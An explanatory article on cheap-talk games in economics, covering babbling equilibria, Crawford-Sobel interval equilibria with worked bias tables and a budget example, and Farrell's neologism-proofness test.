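# Cheap talk: what unverifiable messages can convey when sender and receiver partly disagree

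## Senders, receivers and messages that cannot be checked

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on either party's payoff, binds nobody, and makes claims the listener cannot verify. Much ordinary speech fits this description, as when a job applicant describes her abilities, an analyst recommends a stock, or an AI developer tells a regulator that a new model is safe. In each case, one party has information and the other has to make a decision. Whether the message should change the listener's mind depends on what the speaker stands to gain from that decision.

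Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject two extreme views that economists have tended to take of such talk. One is that nobody has a reason to tell the truth when lying carries no penalty, and the other is that people who can talk will talk their way to a good outcome. They trace the first view to a verbal confusion. A message has no direct effect on anybody's payoff, but it has an indirect one as soon as somebody acts on it, and a misinformed listener may well act in a way that hurts the speaker too. The theory of cheap talk uses a small game to work out how far this indirect effect can keep a speaker honest.

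### The game

The game has two players. The sender (she) knows a fact, which game theorists call the state and write as t. The receiver (he) does not know it, but he chooses the action, a, that settles how both of them fare. Suppose the sender is a manufacturer whose product is either safe or unsafe, and the receiver must approve it or refuse it. Play runs like this:

1. Chance picks the state. Both players know the odds, and these odds are the receiver's prior belief. Say 40 products in 100 are safe.
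2. The sender learns the state.
3. She sends a message, m. It could be "safe", "unsafe" or anything else she cares to say.
4. The receiver hears the message and updates his belief about the state.
5. He approves or refuses, and both players collect their payoffs.

The payoffs depend on the state and the action, and never on the message. That is all the word "cheap" means here.

Suppose the receiver gains 1 if he approves a safe product, loses 1 if he approves an unsafe one, and gets 0 if he refuses. If he thinks the product is safe with probability q, his expected payoff from approving is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so he approves when q is above one half. At his prior belief of 0.4, he refuses.

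Step 4 is where Bayes' rule comes in, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. To apply it, the receiver needs some idea of how the sender talks. Suppose he expects her to say "safe" whenever the product is safe, and also half the time when it is unsafe. Out of 100 products, he will then hear "safe" about all 40 safe ones and about 30 of the 60 unsafe ones. That makes 70 messages, of which 40 are true:

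P(safe | "safe") = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57

That is enough for him to approve. But his estimate depends on when he expects her to say "safe". If he expected her to say it every time, hearing it would leave his estimate at 0.4, and he would refuse.

### What makes a pair of strategies an equilibrium

The receiver's beliefs depend on how the sender chooses her messages, and her choice depends on how she expects him to react. In an equilibrium, her messages and his reactions are consistent with each other. Wolitzky (2024) gives three conditions for this in *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course at MIT. In every state, the sender uses only messages that bring her the best reaction she can get. After every message, the receiver takes the action that is best for him given his beliefs. Those beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from how the sender actually chooses her messages.

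Bayes' rule cannot determine what the receiver should believe after a message that the sender never uses, because the formula would divide by zero. This gap matters a lot in some games but is harmless in cheap talk. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) explain in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments, that the receiver can treat an unused message as if it were one of the used ones, so the sender has no reason to try it.

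The half-honest habit from the last calculation fails the first condition. Since the receiver approves whenever he hears "safe", a manufacturer who wants approval whether or not the product is safe would say it all the time, not just half the time. A manufacturer who does not want an unsafe product approved would never say it falsely. Neither would keep to the habit, so the receiver should not expect it.

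Crawford (2017) points out in *Modeling Strategic Communication* that in equilibrium the sender of a cheap-talk message is in effect telling the receiver, whatever her literal words, that she prefers the reaction she expects to any other she could get from him. The receiver must then work out in which states that would be true.

### Common interests and opposed interests

In the first case, the manufacturer has the same payoffs as the receiver. She gains 1 when he approves a safe product and loses 1 when he approves an unsafe one, perhaps because accidents would ruin her. If he believes her, telling the truth about a safe product gets her 1 and lying gets her 0, while telling the truth about an unsafe product gets her 0 and lying gets her −1. She therefore has no reason to lie, he has no reason to doubt her, and her message tells him whether the product is safe. Each earns 0.4 on average,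 compared with 0 if she had said nothing and he had refused every product.

Full revelation is possible even when payoffs differ, as long as in each state the sender likes the receiver's informed choice for that state at least as much as the choice he would make if informed of any other state. Farrell and Rabin give the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm that could give her a demanding job or an undemanding one. If her ability is high, the demanding job gives Sally 2 and the firm 1. If it is low, the undemanding job gives her 1 and the firm 3. The wrong job gives both nothing. Their payoffs differ, but they agree about which job she should have, so Sally can tell the firm her ability.

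If the sender is a saboteur instead of the manufacturer, her gains are exactly the receiver's losses, so she wants unsafe products approved and safe ones refused. In equilibrium, every message she uses must lead to the same decision, which here is refusal. If her messages made a difference, one would give her the best chance of approval and another the worst. She would send the first only when the product is unsafe and the second only when it is safe. The receiver would conclude from the first that the product is unsafe and refuse it, so that message could not give her the best chance of approval.

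Her messages could still correlate slightly with the truth, as long as none of them raises the receiver's belief above one half, but he could never use what he learned. Wolitzky notes that in games with richer choices, the result requires exactly opposed payoffs. Two parties who merely rank the options in reverse order may differ in how strongly they care about them, and that can leave room for useful talk.

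Most manufacturers want approval whatever the truth, so they agree with the receiver about safe products and disagree about unsafe ones. In the two-decision example, this partial agreement is not enough for their messages to convey any information. If any message won approval, the manufacturer would send it in both states, the receiver's belief would stay at 0.4, and he would refuse. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, makes the general point that if the sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way in every state, with no ties, the receiver ends up taking a single action regardless of what she says.

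So talk can fail for two reasons. Sobel (2007), in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, lists the requirements that what the sender wants must vary with the state and that sender and receiver must have some interest in common. The saboteur meets only the first requirement, while the manufacturer meets only the second because she wants approval in every state.

### Why babbling is always an equilibrium

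Every cheap-talk game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver learns nothing, even if the two players want exactly the same thing. Suppose the receiver ignores all messages, keeps his prior belief of 0.4 and refuses every product. The sender then gets the same result whatever she says, so she loses nothing by saying the same thing in both states or by picking her words at random. If her words are unrelated to the state, Bayes' rule leaves the receiver's belief at 0.4, so he is right to ignore them, and all three conditions for equilibrium hold.

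When the manufacturer has common interests with the receiver, both players get 0 when they could have had 0.4. Neither can fix this alone, because she gains nothing from honesty if he ignores her messages, and acting on them doesn't help him if they carry no information.

Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium absurd in a case like Sally's, where the players share a language and she has no motive to deceive. People start from the usual meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. That seems to describe people accurately, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't refer to the usual meaning of words. Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided the firm understood the code. The equilibrium conditions therefore determine the most that talk can convey, but showing that a given pair of players will convey that much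 requires further argument.

### Who can commit, and who can lie

Cheap talk is one of several models of communication, which can produce very different results with the same players and stakes. Most of these models can be distinguished by whether either player can commit in advance and whether the sender can send a false message. In cheap talk, neither player can commit, and the sender can say anything in any state.

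Costly signalling goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. Nobody commits in advance there either, and the sender may still mislead, but sending a message takes effort or money, and how much depends on what she privately knows. Able workers find a degree easier to get, so an employer can infer ability from the degree. A manufacturer might offer a generous warranty to signal quality in the same way, since it costs her little if the product is sound and a great deal if it is not.

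In models of verifiable disclosure, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed in 1981, the sender cannot commit and cannot lie, but she can be vague or stay silent. If a ball is blue, she can call it "red or blue" but not "red or black". Sometimes the sender can prove a claim in only one direction. In Sobel's example, a pianist can show by playing that she is at least that good, but not that she is no better, because the audience may suspect her of holding back.

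Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011) introduced persuasion with commitment, or Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender binds herself to a reporting rule before she learns the state. The rule may include false reports. If the manufacturer could bind herself to calling only half of her unsafe products safe, the receiver would rationally approve all 70 products she called safe, whereas cheap talk would get her no approvals.

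With delegation, the receiver commits in advance to how he will respond to each message, or lets the sender choose within limits. She can still send false messages, but he can no longer do whatever looks best to him after hearing her. Wolitzky notes that this makes more outcomes possible than under cheap talk.

Cheap talk, disclosure and persuasion can be treated as versions of one game. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) reports an experiment on such a game, in which two settings determine the version played. The first is whether the sender can send false messages. The second is the probability that she can secretly revise her message after announcing a reporting rule and seeing the state. If she can always revise it, her announcement does not bind her, and the game is cheap talk if false messages are allowed. If she can never revise it, the game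 is persuasion. In theory, more commitment leads a sender who can lie to reveal more information, but it leads a sender who cannot lie to reveal less, because she can commit to withholding information.

### From lanterns to partial conflict

Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that talk functions differently between parties with common interests than between parties with opposed ones. He influenced the subject mainly through the philosopher David Lewis, who wanted to know how signals get their meaning. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis used the story of Paul Revere, who waited in 1775 for a signal from the tower of Boston's Old North Church. The sexton can see whether the British troops are staying put, setting out by land or setting out by sea, and he can hang no lantern, one or two. Revere sees the lanterns and goes home, warns of an attack by land, or warns of one by sea.

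In Blume and colleagues' version, the three states are equally likely, and the sexton and Revere each get 8 if Revere's action fits the state and 0 otherwise. A lantern has no meaning in itself, so any code that gives each state its own signal works if both men use it. There are six such codes. Lewis called these combinations signalling systems, and under any of them each man always gets 8. There are also worse equilibria. If the sexton uses the same signal for two of the states, Revere guesses right two times in three, and each man averages about 5.3. If the signal does not depend on the state at all, the average drops to about 2.7.

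For Lewis, a convention picks out one of the six codes. A convention is a regularity that people keep to because they expect one another to keep to it, and it may rest on an agreement, a precedent, or one option standing out. The resulting meaning is rather thin. Lepore and Stone point out in *David Lewis on Convention* that a single lantern could be a report that the British are coming by land or an order to prepare the land defences, and nothing in the game distinguishes the two.

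Most pairs of people fall somewhere between the sexton and Revere, who want the same thing, and the saboteur and her victim, who want opposite things. Two pairs of economists studied these intermediate cases independently at about the same time. Green and Stokey (1980) circulated *A Two-Person Game of Information Transmission* as a working paper, which was not published in a journal until 2007. In their model, the two players may disagree about the prior probabilities as well as about the outcomes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model that became standard.

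Crawford and Sobel put the state on a scale from 0 to 1 and let the receiver choose a number as his action. Both players want a higher action when the state is higher, but the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does. In the simplest version, the receiver's payoff is −(a − t)² and the sender's is −(a − t − b)², so he wants the action t and she wants t + b, where b is her bias. If the receiver took precise reports at face value, a sender in state t would report t + b, so full revelation is impossible however small the bias is. Unless the bias is too large, she can still credibly tell him which of several intervals contains the state.

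## How much a biased sender can convey

A receiver cannot learn the exact state by subtracting the sender's known bias from her report, because she will exaggerate more if she expects him to do so. Suppose the state is 0.60 and she wants an action 0.05 higher than he does. If she reports 0.65, he can subtract 0.05 and recover the truth. But if she expects him to subtract 0.05, she does better by reporting 0.70, and if she expects him to subtract 0.10, she does better by reporting 0.75. Any rule that lets him work out the exact state also lets her choose the state he will believe, and she would choose one slightly above the truth.

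Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender reveals only which interval contains the true value. The size of her bias limits how many intervals there can be and determines their lengths.

### The premises

The model with squared losses, described above, is a special case. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, set out the general version, which rests on four premises:

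- The state and the action are each a single number. The state can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and both players know how likely each part of that range is.
- Each player's payoff is strictly concave in the action. In any state there is one best action, and the payoff drops more and more steeply as the action moves away from it.
- Payoffs satisfy single crossing, which means that the higher the state, the more each player gains from a higher action. If the sender is indifferent between two actions in some state, she prefers the higher one in all higher states and the lower one in all lower states.
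- In every state, the sender's best action is higher than the receiver's. The gap may vary with the state, but it never closes.

The manufacturer doesn't satisfy the third premise, because she gains as much from approval when her product is unsafe as when it is safe. Sobel's example of public spending fits better. In that example, the state is the right amount to spend on a project, and both players want to spend close to that amount, but the sender leans towards spending more.

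### Why every equilibrium divides the scale into intervals

Take an equilibrium in which the receiver's action depends on what he hears, and pick any two of the actions he might take, a lower one a and a higher one a′. The sender can get either by sending the right message. With squared losses she wants the action t + b, so she prefers whichever of the two is nearer to that. She switches from one to the other at the state t* for which her ideal action lies exactly halfway between them:

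t* + b = (a + a′) / 2

The sender prefers a below t* and a′ above it, so the states that lead to a all lie below those that lead to a′. Since this holds for every pair of actions, the states that lead to any one action form an interval.

There are only finitely many intervals because of how the receiver responds to messages. When he takes action a, he knows that the state is no higher than t*. His best action is the average of the states he considers possible, so a is no higher than t* either. That puts a at least b below t* + b, the halfway point between a and a′, so a′ must be at least b above it. Any two actions are therefore at least 2b apart. If b is 0.05, they are at least 0.1 apart, so no more than eleven could fit on a scale from 0 to 1. The true maximum is three. Wolitzky gives the general proof that if the bias exceeds some fixed amount in every state, any two actions differ by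 more than that amount.

A proposed set of intervals is an equilibrium if, at each boundary, the sender is indifferent between the receiver's action for the interval below and the action for the interval above. Single crossing then guarantees that she has no reason to misreport anywhere else. Instead of naming the interval, she could send a number picked at random from inside it, and the receiver would learn exactly as much.

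Crawford and Sobel also showed that the number of intervals has a maximum, and that an equilibrium exists for every number from one, which is babbling, up to that maximum. Wolitzky notes that their proof of this contained an error, which Kandori and Kono corrected in work he dates to 2019. The correction appeared in 2021, and the theorem still holds.

### How long the intervals are

Suppose the state is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action that party prefers. The receiver's best action is then the midpoint of the interval the sender reports.

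Let x, y and z be three boundaries in a row. In state y, the sender wants y + b, and she must be indifferent between the midpoint of the interval below and the midpoint of the interval above. So y + b lies halfway between those midpoints:

y + b = ½ × [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, because a sender at the boundary between them would otherwise be tempted to report the higher one. To remove that temptation, the higher action must overshoot her preferred action by as much as the lower action falls short of it. Her preferred action is b above the boundary, so the higher action must be 2b further from the boundary than the lower one is. Each action is at the midpoint of its interval, so the higher interval must be 4b longer.

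When the sender has an upward bias, low reports are more precise than high ones. She has little reason to understate, so a low report can indicate the state fairly closely. But she is tempted to send a high report even when the state is lower, and she refrains only if that report covers so wide a range of states that the receiver's resulting action would be too high even for her.

If the shortest interval has length ℓ, the n intervals have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on. Together they must fill the scale:

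nℓ + 2bn(n − 1) = 1, so ℓ = [1 − 2bn(n − 1)] / n

This length is positive only if 2bn(n − 1) is less than 1. Two intervals are therefore possible only if the bias is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. The maximum number of intervals is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

Once the bias b reaches 1/4, only babbling is left. The sender can no longer tell the receiver anything about the state, even though both still want a higher action when the state is higher. To see why, consider what would happen if she tried to separate the lowest state, 0, from the others. Reporting 0 truthfully would lead him to choose action 0, and any other message would lead him to choose about ½. In state 0 she wants b, which is closer to ½ than to 0 if b is more than 1/4. So even in state 0 she would rather have him believe the state is average.

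The receiver's loss follows from the lengths. Inside an interval of length L, the average squared distance from the midpoint is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L, so the interval adds L³/12 to his loss. Kishishita and Tsujita (2026), in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, write the total as

1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3

The first term is his loss if the n intervals were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. With no information, his loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

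*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) computes the maximum number of intervals at four levels of bias and uses these maximums as a benchmark for language models acting as senders. The table adds two more levels and the losses that follow from the formula.

| Bias | Most intervals | Shortest | Longest | Receiver's loss | Reduction from 0.0833 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
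| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 | 0.0033 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 0.0132 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.0159 | 81% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.653 | 0.0263 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.740 | 0.0352 | 58% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0% |

The number of intervals is a poor guide to how much the receiver learns. Raising the bias from 0.04 to 0.05 removes one interval, but that interval was only 0.01 long and the loss hardly changes. From 0.05 to 0.08, the number stays at three while the loss rises by nearly two thirds. Kishishita and Tsujita show that the loss never jumps when the number of intervals drops, because the shortest interval has shrunk to nothing by then.

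For a small bias b, the receiver loses roughly b/3 through cheap talk. If he took the action the sender wanted, he would lose only b² each time. At a bias of 0.01, he loses 0.0033 through cheap talk, about 33 times the 0.0001 he would lose by doing what she wanted. Most of this loss comes from the vagueness she needs to be believed, and very little from the difference in what the two want.

### A budget request with a bias of 0.05

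With b = 0.05, the number of intervals n must satisfy n(n − 1) < 10, so there can be at most three (3 × 2 = 6, but 4 × 3 = 12). With three intervals, the shortest has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, and each of the others is 0.2 longer than the one before, which gives 1/3 and 8/15. The boundaries are 0, 2/15, 7/15 and 1, and the receiver's three actions are the midpoints 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15.

These fractions come out as round numbers in a budget. Suppose that the right amount to spend on a project is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $15 million, and that the agency always wants $750,000 more than the legislature would spend if it knew the facts. In the most informative equilibrium, the agency can make three credible statements:

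| What the agency conveys | What the legislature grants |
|---|---|
| The project needs less than $2 million | $1 million |
| It needs between $2 million and $7 million | $4.5 million |
| It needs more than $7 million | $11 million |

If the project needs exactly $2 million, the agency would like $2.75 million, which is halfway between $1 million and $4.5 million. If it needs exactly $7 million, the agency would like $7.75 million, halfway between $4.5 million and $11 million. If the project needs $6 million, the agency would like $6.75 million but will get only $4.5 million if it is honest. Exaggerating would get it $11 million, which is much further from what it wants, so it tells the truth and accepts being underfunded.

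If the agency could also say "between $6 million and $7 million" and get $6.5 million, it would gladly do so. But an agency whose project needs only $5.5 million would say the same thing, since it would like $6.25 million. If the legislature believed the statement, agencies would therefore make it even when it was false.

Back on the scale from 0 to 1, the receiver's loss is the sum of the three cubed lengths divided by 12:

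[(2/15)³ + (1/3)³ + (8/15)³] / 12 ≈ 0.0159

The top interval accounts for almost four fifths of this loss. It is four times as long as the bottom one, so the average squared error is sixteen times as large after the highest report as after the lowest. The typical error overall (the square root of the loss) is about 0.13, more than twice the bias.

### Which equilibrium each player prefers

The same bias of 0.05 also allows an equilibrium with two intervals that meet at 0.4, and the babbling equilibrium, which has a single interval. The receiver's loss is 0.0159 with three intervals, 0.0233 with two and 0.0833 with one, so he prefers three.

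Less obviously, so does the sender, if someone asks her before she learns the state. The receiver always chooses the average of the states he considers possible, so his errors cancel out on average. Whatever equilibrium they play, his average action is ½, the same as the average state, and she cannot push it up by talking. Her bias therefore costs her the same amount, b², in every equilibrium:

sender's expected loss = receiver's expected loss + b²

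The equilibria differ only in how closely the receiver's action follows the state, and the sender cares about that as much as he does. Her losses are 0.0184, 0.0258 and 0.0858. Wolitzky points out that with squared losses and a constant bias, sender and receiver rank the equilibria the same way no matter how the state is distributed.

If the receiver knew the state exactly, the sender would lose only b², or 0.0025, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues note. The vagueness therefore hurts her too, and before learning the state she would be better off if she could commit to not exaggerating. But once she knows the state and he is ready to believe her, she can't resist exaggerating.

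Outside the case of squared losses and a uniform state, the ranking requires an extra condition. Once we choose where the first interval ends, starting from 0, the sender's indifference determines each later boundary in turn. Chen and colleagues' condition is that choosing a higher end for the first interval raises all the later boundaries. If it holds, there is exactly one equilibrium for each possible number of intervals, and both players' expected payoffs rise with that number. Crawford and Sobel proved, again under further assumptions, that the receiver does better in the most informative equilibrium when the two players' preferences become more similar.

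Although the sender and receiver rank the equilibria the same way in advance, the sender may prefer a less informative one once she learns the state. In state 0.45 she wants 0.50, which is what the receiver does if he ignores her, but with three intervals she gets 0.30. She would prefer babbling to the three-interval equilibrium in every state between 0.35 and about 0.57. Chen and colleagues therefore doubt that the shared ranking is a good reason to expect the most informative equilibrium, so predicting which equilibrium will occur requires other arguments.

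The name "most informative" is slightly misleading, because adding an interval usually moves the old boundaries. With two intervals, the receiver can tell 0.38 from 0.42 because the boundary is at 0.4. With three, he learns more on average but can no longer tell those two values apart, because both are in the middle interval.

### When the bias vanishes or the scale has no end

The result that only finitely many intervals are possible depends on the last of the four premises. Suppose instead that the sender wants a lower action than the receiver when the state is low and a higher one when it is high, so that the two agree somewhere in between. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026), a paper on electricity pricing, applies an earlier result that covers this case and finds equilibria with infinitely many messages. The argument about spacing explains why this is possible.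 Actions have to be at least 2b apart, so they can get arbitrarily close together where b shrinks to zero. If the sender's bias points the same way in every state, the number of messages is finite again.

The number of intervals also depends on whether the state is bounded. *On the Number of Bins in Equilibria for Signaling Games* (2019) keeps the bias constant but lets the state be any number, following a bell curve. There is then always an equilibrium with infinitely many intervals. If the state follows an exponential distribution, which has a lowest value but no highest one, the number of intervals is bounded for a bias in one direction and can be infinite for a bias in the other. A constant bias still limits communication because actions must stay a minimum distance apart, but an unbounded range has room for more of them.

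The bias can also depend on something that both players learn before they talk. In Kishishita and Tsujita's model, an employee knows the circumstances of a project and wants a more ambitious version of it than her manager does. The gap between them grows with the employee's potential, which neither of them knows at first, and the firm can publish an assessment of it. In one of their numerical examples, the bias is 1/6 without an assessment, which allows two intervals. With a fully revealing assessment, the bias is equally likely to be 1/15, which allows three intervals, or 4/15, which allows only one. The average loss from imperfect communication rises from 0.0486 to 0.0522. The firm still gains from the assessment in this example, because the benefit of knowing the employee's potential exceeds the added loss, but with other numbers it does better to withhold the assessment.

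### When the state comes in steps

If the state can take only a few values, even a biased sender may be able to reveal it completely. Wolitzky uses an example with four states, 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. When the bias is 3/16, the sender won't always tell the truth. In state 0 she wants the receiver to choose 3/16, and claiming that the state is ¼ gets her within 1/16 of that, while the truth leaves her 3/16 away. But if the bias is 1/8 or less, claiming the next state up leaves her at least as far from what she wants as the truth does, so she has no reason to lie. If the state were continuous, a sender with a bias of 1/8 could reveal at most which of two intervals it was in.

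The example with a bias of 3/16 also shows that what the sender can convey depends on the odds of each state. Suppose she reports only whether the state is in the lower pair or the upper pair. If all four states are equally likely, the receiver responds with 1/8 or 5/8. In state ¼ she wants 7/16, which is closer to 5/8, so she would claim the state is in the upper pair, and the scheme fails. It works if ¼ is four times as likely as 0 and ¾ is four times as likely as ½, because the receiver's responses then rise to 0.2 and 0.7, and 0.2 is closer to what she wants in state ¼. Even with equal odds, she can credibly report whether the state is 0 or one of the other three, which is the familiar pattern of a precise low report and a vague high one.

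Chen and colleagues give a similar example with states 0, ½ and 1, where full revelation is an equilibrium for any bias below 1/4. In general, the sender can reveal every state in an evenly spaced set if the steps between states are at least twice the bias. With a bias of 0.05, the sender can therefore reveal which of ten states spread evenly from 0 to 1 has occurred, but can only indicate which of three intervals contains the state when it is continuous.

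Full revelation depends on the sender having no small lies available. On a continuous scale she can always lie slightly, and Wolitzky notes that full revelation eventually fails if the steps get finer while the bias stays fixed. The receiver must also know that values between the steps cannot occur, so it is not enough for the sender to report in round numbers. This is plausible for the number of engines that failed on a flight, but not for the probability that one will fail on the next.

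### Experts whose advice cannot be unpicked

In the Crawford-Sobel model, the sender knows just one number that the receiver does not. If the receiver learned which action the sender liked best, he could subtract her bias, b, to find his own best action. A patient who learns which treatment his doctor prefers usually can't work out his own best treatment from that. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, show that this difference can let an expert get exactly what she wants.

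They separate actions from outcomes. The receiver wants the outcome to be 0, the sender wants it to be b, and both know that doing nothing leads to some outcome worse than b for each of them. The sender knows what every possible action would lead to. The receiver knows only the general tendency, which is that the outcome falls by μ on average for each unit of action, with random ups and downs whose variance grows by σ² per unit. (Mathematically, the outcomes follow a Brownian motion, the standard model of a continuous random path.)

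Suppose that there is no upper limit on the action and that the sender recommends the smallest action whose outcome is b. The receiver understands that this is her favourite outcome and not his. He also knows that every smaller action leads to something worse, since otherwise she would have recommended it. So if he is going to overrule her, he has to go further than she recommends. Going further by a distance x changes his expected loss from b² to

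(b − μx)² + σ²x

The first part falls as he gets closer to 0 on average, and the second rises because he knows less about what will happen. For a small x, the total changes by about (σ² − 2bμ)x, so he follows her recommendation as long as b is at most σ²/(2μ). If μ and σ² both equal 1, he follows it for any bias up to one half.

When the bias is larger than that, the recommendation can still hold if the range of actions is limited. The path may never get down to b, the sender's ideal outcome, within that range. She then recommends the action that comes closest, which is also the best available action for the receiver. He can't tell whether the recommended action achieves b or only comes closest to it. If it only comes closest, any move away from it makes things worse, and for small moves the expected harm rises very steeply. Aybas and Callander prove that this risk is enough to make him follow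 the recommendation for any bias smaller than the outcome of doing nothing, provided the range of actions is short enough. The larger the bias, the shorter the range must be.

However, it is not enough for the receiver to be unsure how biased the sender is. If he thought that her recommendation might be either ideal for him or too high by b, he would choose something in between, and she would start to exaggerate in response. Aybas and Callander also construct a case in which he knows that his ideal is b away from her recommendation but not in which direction. He follows the recommendation if the two directions are exactly equally likely, but if the odds are even slightly uneven, he departs from it and the equilibrium collapses.

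Another example is more robust. Actions are whole numbers, and the receiver knows that his ideal action is either one or two steps above the recommended one. If he picks the wrong step, the outcome is 100b instead of b. He therefore does better to accept the recommendation than to guess, even though he knows it is too low.

Crawford and Sobel's result is the limiting case as σ² falls towards zero. The receiver can then predict the outcomes of other actions from the one the sender recommends, and on an unlimited range the largest bias at which he will follow her also falls to zero. A receiver who knows that an expert is biased may therefore still follow her precise advice, even when she knows a great deal, but only if he cannot work out from it how to do better.

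## Which equilibrium to expect, and when a statement deserves belief

The budget request has three equilibria, and the legislature's loss is about five times as large when the agency babbles as when it can credibly make three different statements. Predicting how much talk will convey therefore requires predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

Blume and colleagues distinguish the many possible outcomes from the many possible codes, such as Sally's "swordfish" and "sauerkraut". The choice of code doesn't affect anyone's payoff, but it does affect whether the sender is lying.

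### Why the standard tests have no force

Costly signalling games also have many equilibria, and game theorists usually rule some out by asking what the receiver should believe after a message that no sender is expected to send. Suppose employers expect no worker to take a second degree, and a less able worker would lose by taking one even if it convinced everyone that she was able. An employer who meets a worker with two degrees should then conclude that she is able. In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps turned this reasoning into a test, the intuitive criterion, which rejects an equilibrium if some sender would gain by sending an unexpected message and being judged this way.

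In cheap talk, the test cannot rule out any equilibrium outcome, because the choice of message has no direct effect on payoffs and every equilibrium outcome can arise with no messages left unused. A babbling sender can pick at random from all the sentences in English, so that no sentence surprises the receiver. To convey three intervals, she can sort the sentences into three piles and pick at random from the right pile. Blume and colleagues note that even strategic stability, a test based on small mistakes by the players, fails to rule out babbling between players who want the same thing.

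### Farrell's test

The standard tests ignore the fact that people already speak a language. Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, builds a test on it, and the argument has five premises:

1. The players share a language, so the receiver understands the literal meaning even of a statement he did not expect.
2. The language is rich. For any set X of states, there is an unused statement that means "the state is in X". Farrell calls it a neologism.
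3. A receiver who believes the statement rules out all states outside X, keeps his prior odds within X, and takes the action that is then best for him.
4. The statement is credible if X contains exactly those states in which the sender would gain from this, compared with what she gets in the equilibrium.
5. The receiver should believe a credible statement.

If all five hold, an equilibrium in which the sender has a credible neologism cannot last, because the sender would use it. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if it has no credible neologism.

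Blume and colleagues try the test on three small games. In each, two states are equally likely, and the receiver has the same payoffs. He gets 3 if he takes action 1 in state 1 or action 2 in state 2, 0 if he mixes them up, and 2 if he takes a safe action, whatever the state. He therefore plays safe unless he thinks one of the states has a probability above two thirds. Only the sender's payoffs differ between the games:

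| Game | State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common interest | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| I won't tell | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mimic | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In the common-interest game, the receiver takes the safe action under babbling, and the sender gets 2. If the receiver believed the statement "the state is 1", the sender would get 3 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so she gains from being believed only when the statement is true. The statement is therefore credible, so babbling fails the test. Full revelation passes because the sender already gets her highest possible payoff in each state.

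"I won't tell" gives the opposite result. Full revelation is an equilibrium and gives the sender a payoff of 1. But if she says "I won't tell you", meaning that the state is 1 or 2, and the receiver believes her, he plays safe and she gets 2 in both states. So full revelation fails the test and babbling passes. Farrell and Rabin use a similar game, in which Sally knows which of two jobs needs doing and wants the firm to hire her as a manager before she tells. The revealing equilibrium holds only if the firm interprets "I refuse to tell you" as naming one of the two jobs, which Farrell and Rabin find ludicrous. They therefore reject the rule that talk will convey as much as the incentives allow.

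In Mimic, babbling is the only equilibrium outcome. If the sender revealed state 2, she would get −1, so she would rather claim state 1 and get 1. But when the equilibrium is babbling, the statement "the state is 1" is credible, because it would raise her payoff from 2 to 3 in state 1 and lower it from 2 to 1 in state 2. No equilibrium of Mimic is therefore neologism-proof.

The same thing happens in the budget example. In the equilibrium with three statements, the agency gets $11 million if its project needs more than $7 million. Suppose it could say "more than $11.33 million". A legislature that believed this would grant about $13.17 million. An agency that needs exactly $11.33 million wants $12.08 million, which is halfway between the two grants, so only agencies that need more than $11.33 million gain from the new statement. This makes the statement credible, so the equilibrium fails.

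With a uniform state and squared losses, such a statement exists whenever the top interval is longer than twice the bias. If the bias is below one half, this holds in every equilibrium, so the test rejects them all, even babbling when it is the only equilibrium. Sobel remarks that credible neologisms typically rule out all equilibria.

### What the sender gets if she says nothing

Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. If Sally wants whichever job suits her ability, "my ability is high" is self-signalling. If she wants the demanding job regardless, the statement is not self-signalling, because she would also want the firm to believe it if her ability were low. "My ability is low" isn't self-signalling either, because she would not want the firm to believe it even if it were true.

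Whether the sender wants to be believed depends on what the receiver would do otherwise, and this is the difficulty in Mimic. Farrell's test compares being believed when claiming "the state is 1" with the safe action the receiver would take under babbling. But if senders in state 1 start making this claim, a receiver who doesn't hear it should infer that the state is 2 and take action 2. The sender in state 2 would then get −1 without the claim and 1 if it is believed, so she makes it too, and the receiver no longer has any reason to believe it.

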